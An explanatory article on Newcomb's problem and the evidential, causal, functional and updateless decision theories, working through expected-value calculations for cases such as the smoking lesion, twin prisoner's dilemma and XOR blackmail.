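# Newcomb's problem and logical decision theories: does the one-boxing agent choose, or is it only read?

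## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do the two classical theories disagree about it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of each option's outcome. The agent faces two boxes and may take one or both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and either puts a million dollars in one box or leaves it empty, depending on the forecast. Two widely held rules of rational choice give opposite answers about what the agent should do, and philosophers have argued over them for more than fifty years.

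William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem. It reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation, then published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". He returned to it in 1974 and 1993, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008).

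### The game

One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

The order of events matters. The predictor first examines the agent and forms a prediction. If it expects the agent to take only the opaque box, it puts the million inside; if it expects the agent to take both, it leaves the opaque box empty. After that nobody touches the contents. Only then does the agent choose, knowing all of these rules but not which prediction the predictor made. There are four possible payoffs:

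| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked readers to have enormous confidence in the predictor but gave no percentage. Later writers usually give one. The discussion below uses the figure from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*, in which 99% of the predictor's past predictions were correct.

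The predictor must be 99% accurate both for people who take one box and for people who take two. If 99% of players took both boxes, a predictor could be right 99% of the time without any skill by always forecasting "both", and the opaque box would always be empty. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) therefore requires equal accuracy for both kinds of player. Its other conditions rule out the usual ways of avoiding the problem. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the player has ample time to think and is free, in the ordinary sense, to reach a new conclusion. Players care only about the money and do not take later rounds into account.

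### Two ways to compute an expected value

The classical theories share a method. Each scores an option by its expected value, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. The quarrel is over which probabilities to use as the weights. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, write both rules in one notation, which makes the difference easy to see. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an option A by

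> EEV(A) = Σ C(O | A) × V(O)

and causal decision theory (CDT) scores it by

> CEV(A) = Σ C(A □→ O) × V(O).

O is a possible outcome, V(O) is how much the agent values it (here, the number of dollars), and Σ means summing over all outcomes. C is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, from 0 to 1. C(O | A) is its credence in O on the supposition that it does in fact choose A. The second formula instead uses "A □→ O", which means "if the agent were to choose A, then O would result". We judge this by imagining that the agent chooses A while everything before the act, including yesterday's prediction, stays as it was.

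The two formulas agree in most decisions. For example, a student should expect a better chance of passing an exam if she studies, because studying causes passing. The formulas can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem.

Start with EDT. On the supposition that the agent takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and that the million is there:

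> one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

On the supposition that the agent takes both, there is only a 1% chance that the predictor got it wrong and filled the opaque box:

> both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box, and by a wide margin.

For CDT, let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. The boxes are already on the table and nothing the agent does now can change their contents, so the same p goes into both lines:

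> one box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
>
> both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

In causal decision theory, two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000, whether the agent is nearly certain that the box is full or nearly certain that it is empty. A causal decision theorist can agree that one-boxing is excellent evidence of a full box. She only denies that this evidence is a reason to one-box.

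The causal formula began as a response to Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker suggested to David Lewis replacing conditional probabilities with probabilities of "if I were to" sentences. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. They described the evidential quantity as an act's news value, meaning how glad the agent would be to learn that it was going to perform the act. They argued that a good choice aims at good results rather than good news.

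EDT is appealing for its simplicity. It needs only the agent's credences and desires, whereas CDT also needs a notion of causal influence, which philosophers have never agreed on how to define. Newcomb's problem therefore matters beyond the puzzle itself, because if two-boxing is right, a theory of rational choice needs causation, and if one-boxing is right, it may not.

### How good the predictor has to be

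The puzzle doesn't depend on a predictor that is right 99% of the time, which may sound like science fiction, because evidential reasoning favors one-boxing even when the predictor is only very slightly better than a coin toss. Let r be the predictor's accuracy. The evidential value of one-boxing is $1,000,000r, and the evidential value of two-boxing is (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r. One-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever r is greater than 0.5005.

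*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) uses a predictor with 90% accuracy, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses one with 95%. The other rows follow from the same calculation.

| Accuracy | Evidential value of one box | Evidential value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
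| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

At 50% accuracy the prediction carries no information, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, by the same $1,000 margin. The threshold is close to 50% because the visible prize is so much smaller than the hidden one. It equals one half plus half the ratio of the visible prize to the hidden one, so it would rise to 55% with $100,000 in the transparent box and to 95% with $900,000.

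So the two theories still disagree in cases that someone could stage today. Neal bases his argument on such cases, describing predictors who use only statistical patterns among people. He thinks most readers will see that two-boxing is right in such ordinary settings.

At the other end of the table, where the predictor is perfect, some theorists hold that the agent should take one box, since she is certain to leave with either a million or a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argued that even then, an agent who takes one box and finds the million would have done better by taking both. The causal formula doesn't include r, the predictor's accuracy, so someone who uses it has no reason to treat 100% as special.

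### The dominance argument

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't need expected values. The opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates taking one, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world, and it seems plain that nobody should choose a dominated option.

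Both camps agree, though, that the dominance principle is false when stated without qualification. Spencer and Wells give the example of a moviegoer who parks her car and meets an extortionist who will smash her windshield, which would cost $1,000 to replace, unless she pays him $10. She might reason that the windshield will be either broken or whole when she returns, and that either way she will be $10 better off if she doesn't pay. This reasoning is absurd because paying keeps the windshield whole, and dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the acts.

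The two theories disagree about what kind of independence the dominance argument needs. A causal decision theorist requires causal independence, meaning that the agent has no influence over which state obtains. The agent can't influence what is in the opaque box, so the causalist accepts the argument. An evidential decision theorist requires probabilistic independence, meaning that the act doesn't change how likely the states are. The credence that the box is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the evidentialist rejects the argument and thinks the two-boxer has repeated the moviegoer's mistake. The causalist thinks the resemblance is superficial, because the moviegoer could influence what happened to her windshield.

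*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version of another argument for two-boxing, in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent knows her advice in advance and can follow it without waiting for the signal, or even without having such a friend. One-boxers have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that it is rational to act against the known advice of a well-informed friend who wants the agent to have as much money as possible. However, 99% of the people who follow the advice will go home with $1,000.

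Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but reject the causal version of dominance, partly because of a case they call the Frustrater. An envelope holds $40, and two opaque boxes, A and B, hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the whole $100 in box B if it expected the agent to take A, and in box A if it expected the agent to take B. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The causal expected values of A and B must add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and the envelope never has the highest causal expected value. Yet an agent who takes either box will very probably find it empty. Spencer and Wells judge that a rational agent takes the envelope, and they develop the case into a counterexample to causal dominance. They base two-boxing on a different principle, about which facts can guide a choice. Their argument still supports two-boxing,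 but it suggests that "either way I get more" is a weaker reason for it than it seems.

### The smoking lesion

The usual reason for distrusting EDT is another imaginary case, the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself does no harm. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

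Nearly everyone says she should smoke, since abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her from anything. But smoking is evidence of the lesion, and the lesion causes cancer, so an agent who follows EDT abstains. In the extreme case where everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the evidential values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. An agent who follows CDT smokes, because her chance of cancer is the same whatever she does.

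Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points out that statisticians call this structure confounding, in which a common cause makes two things go together although neither causes the other. Measuring what smoking does requires comparing what would happen if someone made everybody smoke with what would happen if someone made everybody stop. Comparing people who happen to smoke with people who happen not to is a different calculation and doesn't measure that effect. The case has a historical model in the 1950s, when tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and the cancer, presumably believing that people who accepted this would keep smoking. The evidential formula implies that those people should have quit anyway.

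Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey answered with the tickle defence. They argued that a reflective agent already knows the beliefs and desires (the "tickle") through which the lesion would affect her choice, so smoking gives her no further evidence of cancer and EDT lets her smoke. By the same reasoning, an EDT agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, Huttegger recounts that Brian Skyrms showed such deliberation does not always end in two-boxing.

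An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes another odd case, in which the predictor threatens, before the agent chooses, to reveal what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. The EDT agent pays. If she saw the contents, her choice would no longer be evidence about them, so she would take both boxes whatever she saw. A good predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Refusing to pay is therefore worth about $11,000 to her, while paying and then one-boxing is worth $890,000. She pays to avoid information she could have had for free. A CDT agent would pay nothing, since she means to take both boxes in any case.

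### How philosophers answer

Nozick, quoted in *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which answer it is, and many on each side think the other side is being silly. Philosophers were still divided in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* shows that, of the 1,071 people who answered the question, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) Another 714, or 40% of all 1,785 respondents, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

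Specialists lean much more strongly towards two-boxing. Among 48 decision theorists in the same survey, 73% (roughly 35 people) favoured two boxes and 21% (roughly 10) favoured one, according to the tabulation in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Studying the dominance argument may make people find it more convincing, or people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to enter the field. The survey results can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

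Much of the case against one-boxing depends on treating the prediction like the lesion. Both lie in the past, both are correlated with what the agent does, and the agent can now alter neither. Yet the lesion would be the same however its bearer reasoned about smoking, while the predictor filled the box only after examining the agent. It might have used statistics about similar people, a brain scan, an inspection of the agent's code or a full simulation, but in each case it was trying to read the choice that the agent is about to make. Defenders of a third family of theories, the logical decision theories, think that this difference justifies taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. Two-boxers reply that the reading is over, and that the agent can now decide only whether to take the extra $1,000. Whether they are right depends on whether an agent that takes one box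 chooses the outcome or only carries out what the predictor read.

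## What does an agent choose, according to functional decision theory?

According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of the mathematical function she uses to decide. This function takes her beliefs and goals as input and returns an action, which her body then carries out. If a predictor has already computed the same function, the function's output also determines what the predictor expected, and therefore what is in the opaque box.

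According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent who follows functional decision theory asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, counting every place where that output makes a difference. Under the classical theories, she would ask which act would be the best news (EDT) or would cause the best outcome (CDT).

### From timeless to functional decision theory

FDT answers a challenge that Nozick set for one-boxers in 1969. He favoured taking both boxes, and asked his opponents why an agent should ignore dominance in Newcomb's problem but follow it in cases like the smoking lesion. Gibbard and Harper later argued that the cases have the same structure, so a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain. Anyone who wants to take one box and smoke must show how the predictor differs from the lesion.

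Yudkowsky and Soares name Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) as one of the forerunners of FDT, and credit him with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Wei Dai described updateless decision theory on the forum LessWrong in 2009. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky introduced a new way of drawing the problem. Soares and Levinstein (2017) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT took shape largely in unpublished conversations. They describe it as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

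Yudkowsky began by imagining two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both transistor by transistor but hasn't done the multiplication. A reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she thinks the two equally likely. She sees almost no chance that Mongolia will show the first number and Neptune the second, because she knows both are computing the same product. If her uncertainties about the two screens were independent, she would give that outcome a 25% chance.

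Once an observer knows everything physical that could connect two dice throws, seeing one result tells her nothing more about the other. But she can know every physical detail of two calculators computing the same product and still learn about the one on Neptune by looking at the one in Mongolia, because she hasn't worked out the answer that follows from the facts she already has. Yudkowsky therefore added a variable for the product to the diagram of causes, with arrows running from it to both screens. The variable represents how the observer's uncertainty about one screen is linked to her uncertainty about the other. It does not mean that the number 669186 physically acts on the calculators.

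He then represented an agent's decision in the same way. Suppose that Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven o'clock the experimenters copy him, run the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fill the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At eight o'clock the original Andy chooses. If the copying went well, the two Andys must give the same answer, just as the two calculators must. A diagram that shows only physical causes leaves out this connection, so Yudkowsky added a variable for the output of Andy's decision process, with arrows to both Andys.

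He also accused causal decision theorists of treating themselves as exceptions. A causal theorist who has watched a thousand games can infer what is in the box from another player's choice, but when his own turn comes, he calculates as though his choice had no connection with the prediction. The accusation is only partly fair, because a causal theorist can hold the same beliefs about himself as about everyone else and still leave those beliefs out of the calculation.

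### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the calculators subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, both depend on that function, in that they would behave differently if its output were different.

If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if the two have different designs and no signal passes between them. The match would be just as reliable if aliens had discovered arithmetic independently and built the second calculator on the far side of the universe, so the shared history of calculators on Earth, which all descend from the same inventions, does not explain it.

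In the second example, a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays. What she writes depends causally on the display. It also depends subjunctively on the sum, because she would have written something different if the answer had been different. Causal dependence is therefore one kind of subjunctive dependence, and an FDT agent considers every dependence that a CDT agent considers, plus some that a CDT agent leaves out.

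The third example involves neither kind of dependence. The Parisian calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is a calculator in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the prediction in Newcomb's problem is like the second calculator's display. To forecast the choice, the predictor must have some accurate representation of how the agent decides, whether in her head, on paper or in a computer. Their answer to Nozick's challenge is that the lesion has no such representation. A less accurate representation weakens the prediction's dependence on how the agent decides without removing it, just as a faulty calculator is still some guide to the sum.

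### Intervening on an act and on a function

The formulas for the two theories look almost alike:

> CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
>
> FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, x is what she has observed (also written Obs), and V is the value of the outcome. G is her graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever depends on it. E(V | …) is the expected value supposing what follows the bar, and "argmax over a" means the action a that makes this expected value greatest.

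The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of causal diagrams. To apply do(Act = a), the agent sets the variable Act to a, follows the arrows leading out of it, and recalculates everything they reach, leaving the rest of the diagram unchanged. In Pearl's method, this operation represents an intervention rather than an observation.

In the CDT formula, the agent sets her physical act. No arrow leads from the act to the prediction, so the contents of the box stay the same whichever act she sets. In the FDT formula, she sets the output of her decision function, which has arrows to both her act and the prediction.

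| | What the agent sets | What changes with it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her physical act | Her payoff | The prediction and the contents of the box |
| FDT | The output of her decision function | Her act, the prediction, the contents of the box and her payoff | The predictor's accuracy and the rules of the game |

Soares and Levinstein summarize this in the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." An FDT agent keeps the procedure she is already following and asks what would happen if that procedure reached a different conclusion. The result is still a recommendation about what to do. The slogan could mislead readers into thinking that she reviews other decision theories and picks the most profitable one to have.

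The two formulas also use the observation x differently. A CDT agent adds x to the facts she takes for granted. An FDT agent uses it to identify which output she is choosing, because the same function may give one answer when she sees a full box and another when she sees an empty one. The difference doesn't matter in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses.

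The FDT formula may look circular, because the agent is trying to compute FDT(P, G, x) and her model of the world already contains a variable with that name. Yudkowsky and Soares answer two separate worries about this.

An agent following functional decision theory doesn't need to know her decision before she makes it, because she can reason about a value using only a name for it. Someone who hasn't multiplied 678 by 987 can still use the expression "678 × 987" to refer to the product and work out what would follow if it were odd. Similarly, the agent's variable is a label for an answer she doesn't have yet. She sets it to "one box" and notes the expected value, does the same for "both boxes", and outputs the better one.

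The other worry is that a model containing a complete description of itself would have to be larger than itself. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, proved in 1938, shows that it would not, because one can write a program that has access to its own full text and can calculate with it. Such a program can use a piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as the material the instruction applies to. Here is an example in English: *Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"* Anyone who obeys this instruction produces an exact copy of it, although the part in quotation marks is only half as long as the whole. A decision procedure can refer to itself in the same way.

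Kleene's theorem shows that an agent can represent her own decision function, but it doesn't show which other things would change if the function had a different output. The formula takes that information from the graph G, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a general method for constructing such a graph.

### The calculation for Newcomb's problem

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the output of the decision function determines the agent's act. The output and the predictor's 99% accuracy together determine the prediction, which determines whether the box is full. The agent considers each output in turn.

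First she sets the output to "one box". Her body then takes one box, and the chance that the predictor filled it is 99%:

> one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Next she sets the output to "both boxes". Her body then takes both, and the chance that the opaque box is full falls to 1%:

> both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The first value is higher, so the function outputs "one box" and the agent takes one box. The figures are the same as those for EDT. (The paper by Yudkowsky and Soares gives $999,000 as the evidential value of one-boxing, but this is a slip, since their own probabilities yield $990,000.)

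An agent who can do this calculation can also foresee its result. She becomes nearly certain that she will take one box, and so about 99% sure that the opaque box is full. A CDT agent with the same belief would value one box at $990,000 and both boxes at $991,000, and would take both. It may seem, then, that she should also change her mind and take the extra $1,000.

The FDT agent thinks that the box is full because she thinks that her function outputs "one box". To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that it outputs "both boxes", which removes her reason for expecting a full box. She therefore values taking both at $11,000, as before, rather than $991,000. She can repeat this reasoning as often as she likes and still prefer one box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to a mathematician who supposes that Fermat's last theorem is false. The mathematician should also expect elliptic curves,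 which figure in the theorem's proof, to have different properties.

Two-boxers will object that if the box is full, nothing the agent supposes can empty it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and neither they nor an FDT agent with a good grasp of physics thinks that the choice sends a signal into the past. They object that two-boxers imagine the agent's act changing while the prediction stays the same, even though an accurate predictor derived that prediction from the agent's own decision function. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum itself is still 7336.

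This reply also changes the argument from dominance. Taking both boxes is better "either way" only if one holds the prediction fixed. If one instead holds fixed the link between the function's output and the prediction, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. Each theory therefore has its own notion of dominance, and appealing to that notion only restates the theory, so neither side can use dominance to persuade the other. Yudkowsky and Soares rely instead on how much the followers of each theory can expect to earn.

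### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The same reasoning applies when no predictor is involved. In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
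| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

A CDT agent reasons that her act does not influence her twin's. Whatever the twin does, defecting brings her $1,000 more, so she defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

An FDT agent regards her decision and her twin's as a single output, produced in two rooms. If her reasoning ends in "cooperate", so does her twin's, and she gets $1,000,000. If it ends in "defect", so does her twin's, and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates. Her payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with cooperation in place of one-boxing, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent can think of the predictor as someone whose mind contains a copy of her.

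The agent doesn't cooperate out of kindness or in the hope of a later reward. If the other prisoner decided by tossing a coin, the agent's output would determine only her own act, and she would defect for the same reason a CDT agent would.

An exact twin is an extreme case, so it matters how far the reasoning extends to people who are only somewhat alike. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. Agents who follow CDT, and know this about one another, stay at home unless they are convinced that the others will vote. Agents who follow FDT know that the others are reasoning as they are, so they vote. This works for ten agents with the same decision theory, but ordinary voters have different habits and reasons for voting, and it is unclear how much of one voter's decision the others share. Soares and Levinstein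 accept that FDT needs an account, which they don't have, of when two different algorithms are similar enough.

### Why FDT is not evidential decision theory

An EDT agent also takes one box and cooperates with her twin, with the same expected values as an FDT agent. But when she imagines acting otherwise, she keeps all the correlations, whereas an FDT agent keeps only those that come from something depending on her function's output.

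Yudkowsky and Soares show how much this matters with a simple case. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she will then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she follows EDT and happens to expect that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had hit her, in which case she would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her expectation. An FDT agent takes the $100 because she recognizes that choosing it doesn't cause a ray to hit her.

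Similarly, in the smoking lesion problem, an arrow leads from the decision function to the act of smoking, but none leads from the function to the cancer. The probability of cancer is therefore the same whether the agent sets the output to "smoke" or to "abstain", so she smokes.

It is harder to explain how the lesion and the smoking come to be correlated in the first place. A lesion can't alter the output of a fixed function, as Soares and Levinstein point out about a related case, any more than an illness can alter the sum of two numbers. It can only affect which function the agent is running, or whether her body obeys it. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion changes her desires. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it she mildly dislikes smoking. Different desires make for different decision functions, and she can't tell which one is hers. Let p be the probability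 that she has the lesion, and q the probability that she would smoke if she didn't have it. The function that includes the liking for smoking then compares:

> smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
>
> abstain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

She values surviving at $1,000,000, so a 1% chance of surviving is worth $10,000 and a 99% chance is worth $990,000. The second half of each line is the same, because if she has no lesion, a different function controls what she does. Smoking is worth p × $1,000 more than not smoking, which is $500 if p is one half.

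It is strange for an agent to have to decide without knowing what she wants, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion problem. They add that it is unfair to EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would give the agent no evidence about the lesion. Her evidence must therefore come from people who decide differently from her, though nobody has told her this.

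Another lesion case, which Soares and Levinstein take from the philosopher James Joyce, is harder for FDT. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot. Killing him would be worth 10 to her country, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. 20% of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Of these people, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without the lesion, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

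By these figures, two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so the evidential value of shooting is about −17, and an EDT agent does not shoot. Soares and Levinstein analyze a version in which some people automatically shoot or refrain, whatever FDT recommends, and the lesion makes automatic shooting more likely. When FDT does determine what the agent does, her chance of having the lesion is still one in five, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she shoots.

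Proponents of functional decision theory concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors that the agent's decision cannot affect. Two-boxers say much the same about the empty box in Newcomb's problem. Both refuse to judge a choice by how people who make it fare on average, but they disagree about whether the choice affects the prediction.

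Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a cleaner case against EDT, the XOR blackmail problem, which Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always right and always honest finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a letter asking for it. He sends the letter in just two cases: the house is sound and she would pay, or it has termites and she would refuse. ("XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two", here having termites or being willing to pay.) She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

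| | She would pay on receiving the letter | She would refuse on receiving the letter |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent takes the letter as given, so she considers only the two cases in which it arrives. She can be sure that the house is sound if she pays, in which case she loses only $1,000, and that it has termites if she refuses, so she pays. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because no hidden desire connects the termites with her choice. Even if she knows her own mind perfectly, she may still regard paying as evidence that the house is sound.

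An FDT agent compares the two columns. Let t be the probability of termites before the letter came. Her function's output has no effect on termites, so t is the same in both columns:

> pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 expected loss
>
> refuse: t × $1,000,000 expected loss

If t is 10%, a homeowner who would pay loses $100,900 on average, and one who would refuse loses $100,000. Paying doesn't rid a house of termites; it only changes which homeowners get the predictor's letter. Anyone who knows that a homeowner follows EDT can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house is sound. The FDT agent refuses, even though a homeowner who refuses gets the letter only if her house is infested.

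A CDT agent refuses too, because paying wouldn't remove the termites. But the two agents would disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent would say that the letter would have come anyway and that she would have lost $1,000 on top of the termite damage, which would mean that a predictor who is never wrong had made a mistake. The FDT agent would say that the predictor would never have sent the letter. She says this with the letter in her hand, so to decide, she has to consider a situation that she can see is not her own.

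## What does it mean to decide without updating on what one sees?

An agent decides without updating when it picks the plan that looked best before it observed anything, and uses what it observes only to find out which part of the plan applies. The homeowner with the blackmail letter decides this way. She knows that the letter has arrived, but she still counts the cases in which it wouldn't have. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) makes this a general rule. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, his August 2009 post did not yet use that name.

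### Choosing the policy first

A policy is a complete assignment of actions to possible observations. A driver who may see a red or a green light, and may stop or go, has four: stop at both, go at both, stop only at red, or stop only at green. An agent who follows UDT proceeds like this:

1. She lists the policies open to her.
2. She works out the expected value of each from her prior, meaning the probabilities she held before she observed anything.
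3. She selects the policy with the highest value.
4. She checks what she has observed and does whatever the policy assigns to it.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy f as

> EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

E is a complete possible history, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent's algorithm implemented f. No observation appears in the formula, so the agent can do the calculation once, before anything happens, and afterwards only look up her actions.

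Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and all its memories and sensory data. The world is a program that calls this algorithm as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. If the algorithm returns "one box" for a certain input, every call with that input receives "one box", and any other program logically bound to give the same answer gives it too. The algorithm compares its possible outputs by working out how the whole world program would run under each. This calculation is done by a "mathematical intuition", a component whose workings Dai left as an open problem.

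His first version, UDT1, chose only the best output for the input it had received. In February 2010 he published a correction, UDT1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. The difference matters in a game for two copies of an agent. One copy sees the number 1 and the other sees 2. Each presses button A or button B, and they win only if they press different buttons. For the copy that sees 1, A is best if the algorithm returns B on seeing 2, and B is best if it returns A, so considering one input at a time doesn't determine which button to press. Comparing whole policies shows that two of them win, and the copies will follow the same one if they break the tie in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state FDT in terms of policies, because of some multi-agent problems, although their published formula sets one action at a time.

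Despite the name, an updateless agent still uses evidence, as an example of Dai's shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, which come out one by one. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and she earns a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy, written before the first draw, is to state 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 for the second if the first was red, and 3/8 for the third if the first two were red. Someone who revised her beliefs after each draw would state the same numbers. The two ways of deciding give different answers only when what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens to her in another.

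### A full box in plain sight

In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both full. If she sees the million, should she still leave the $1,000?

An updateless agent answers by scoring policies as they stood before she looked. Let q be the chance that she takes both boxes if she finds the second one empty, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time about what she would do on finding it full. The two options for a full box are then worth

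> take one box when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
>
> take both boxes when it is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Whatever q is, the first line is larger by at least $979,010. Both lines are highest when q is 1, so the best policy is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, for an expected $990,010. Taking the $1,000 when the second box is empty costs her nothing, because the predictor forecast only what she would do if it were full.

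The problem has to specify carefully what the predictor forecasts. In some versions it forecasts only whether the agent will take one box, and an agent who sees the contents could resolve to take one box only if the million is missing. If the predictor fills the box, she takes both, and if it leaves the box empty, she takes one, so every forecast is wrong and no accurate predictor is possible. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this by making the prediction depend on the agent's policy rather than on her act.

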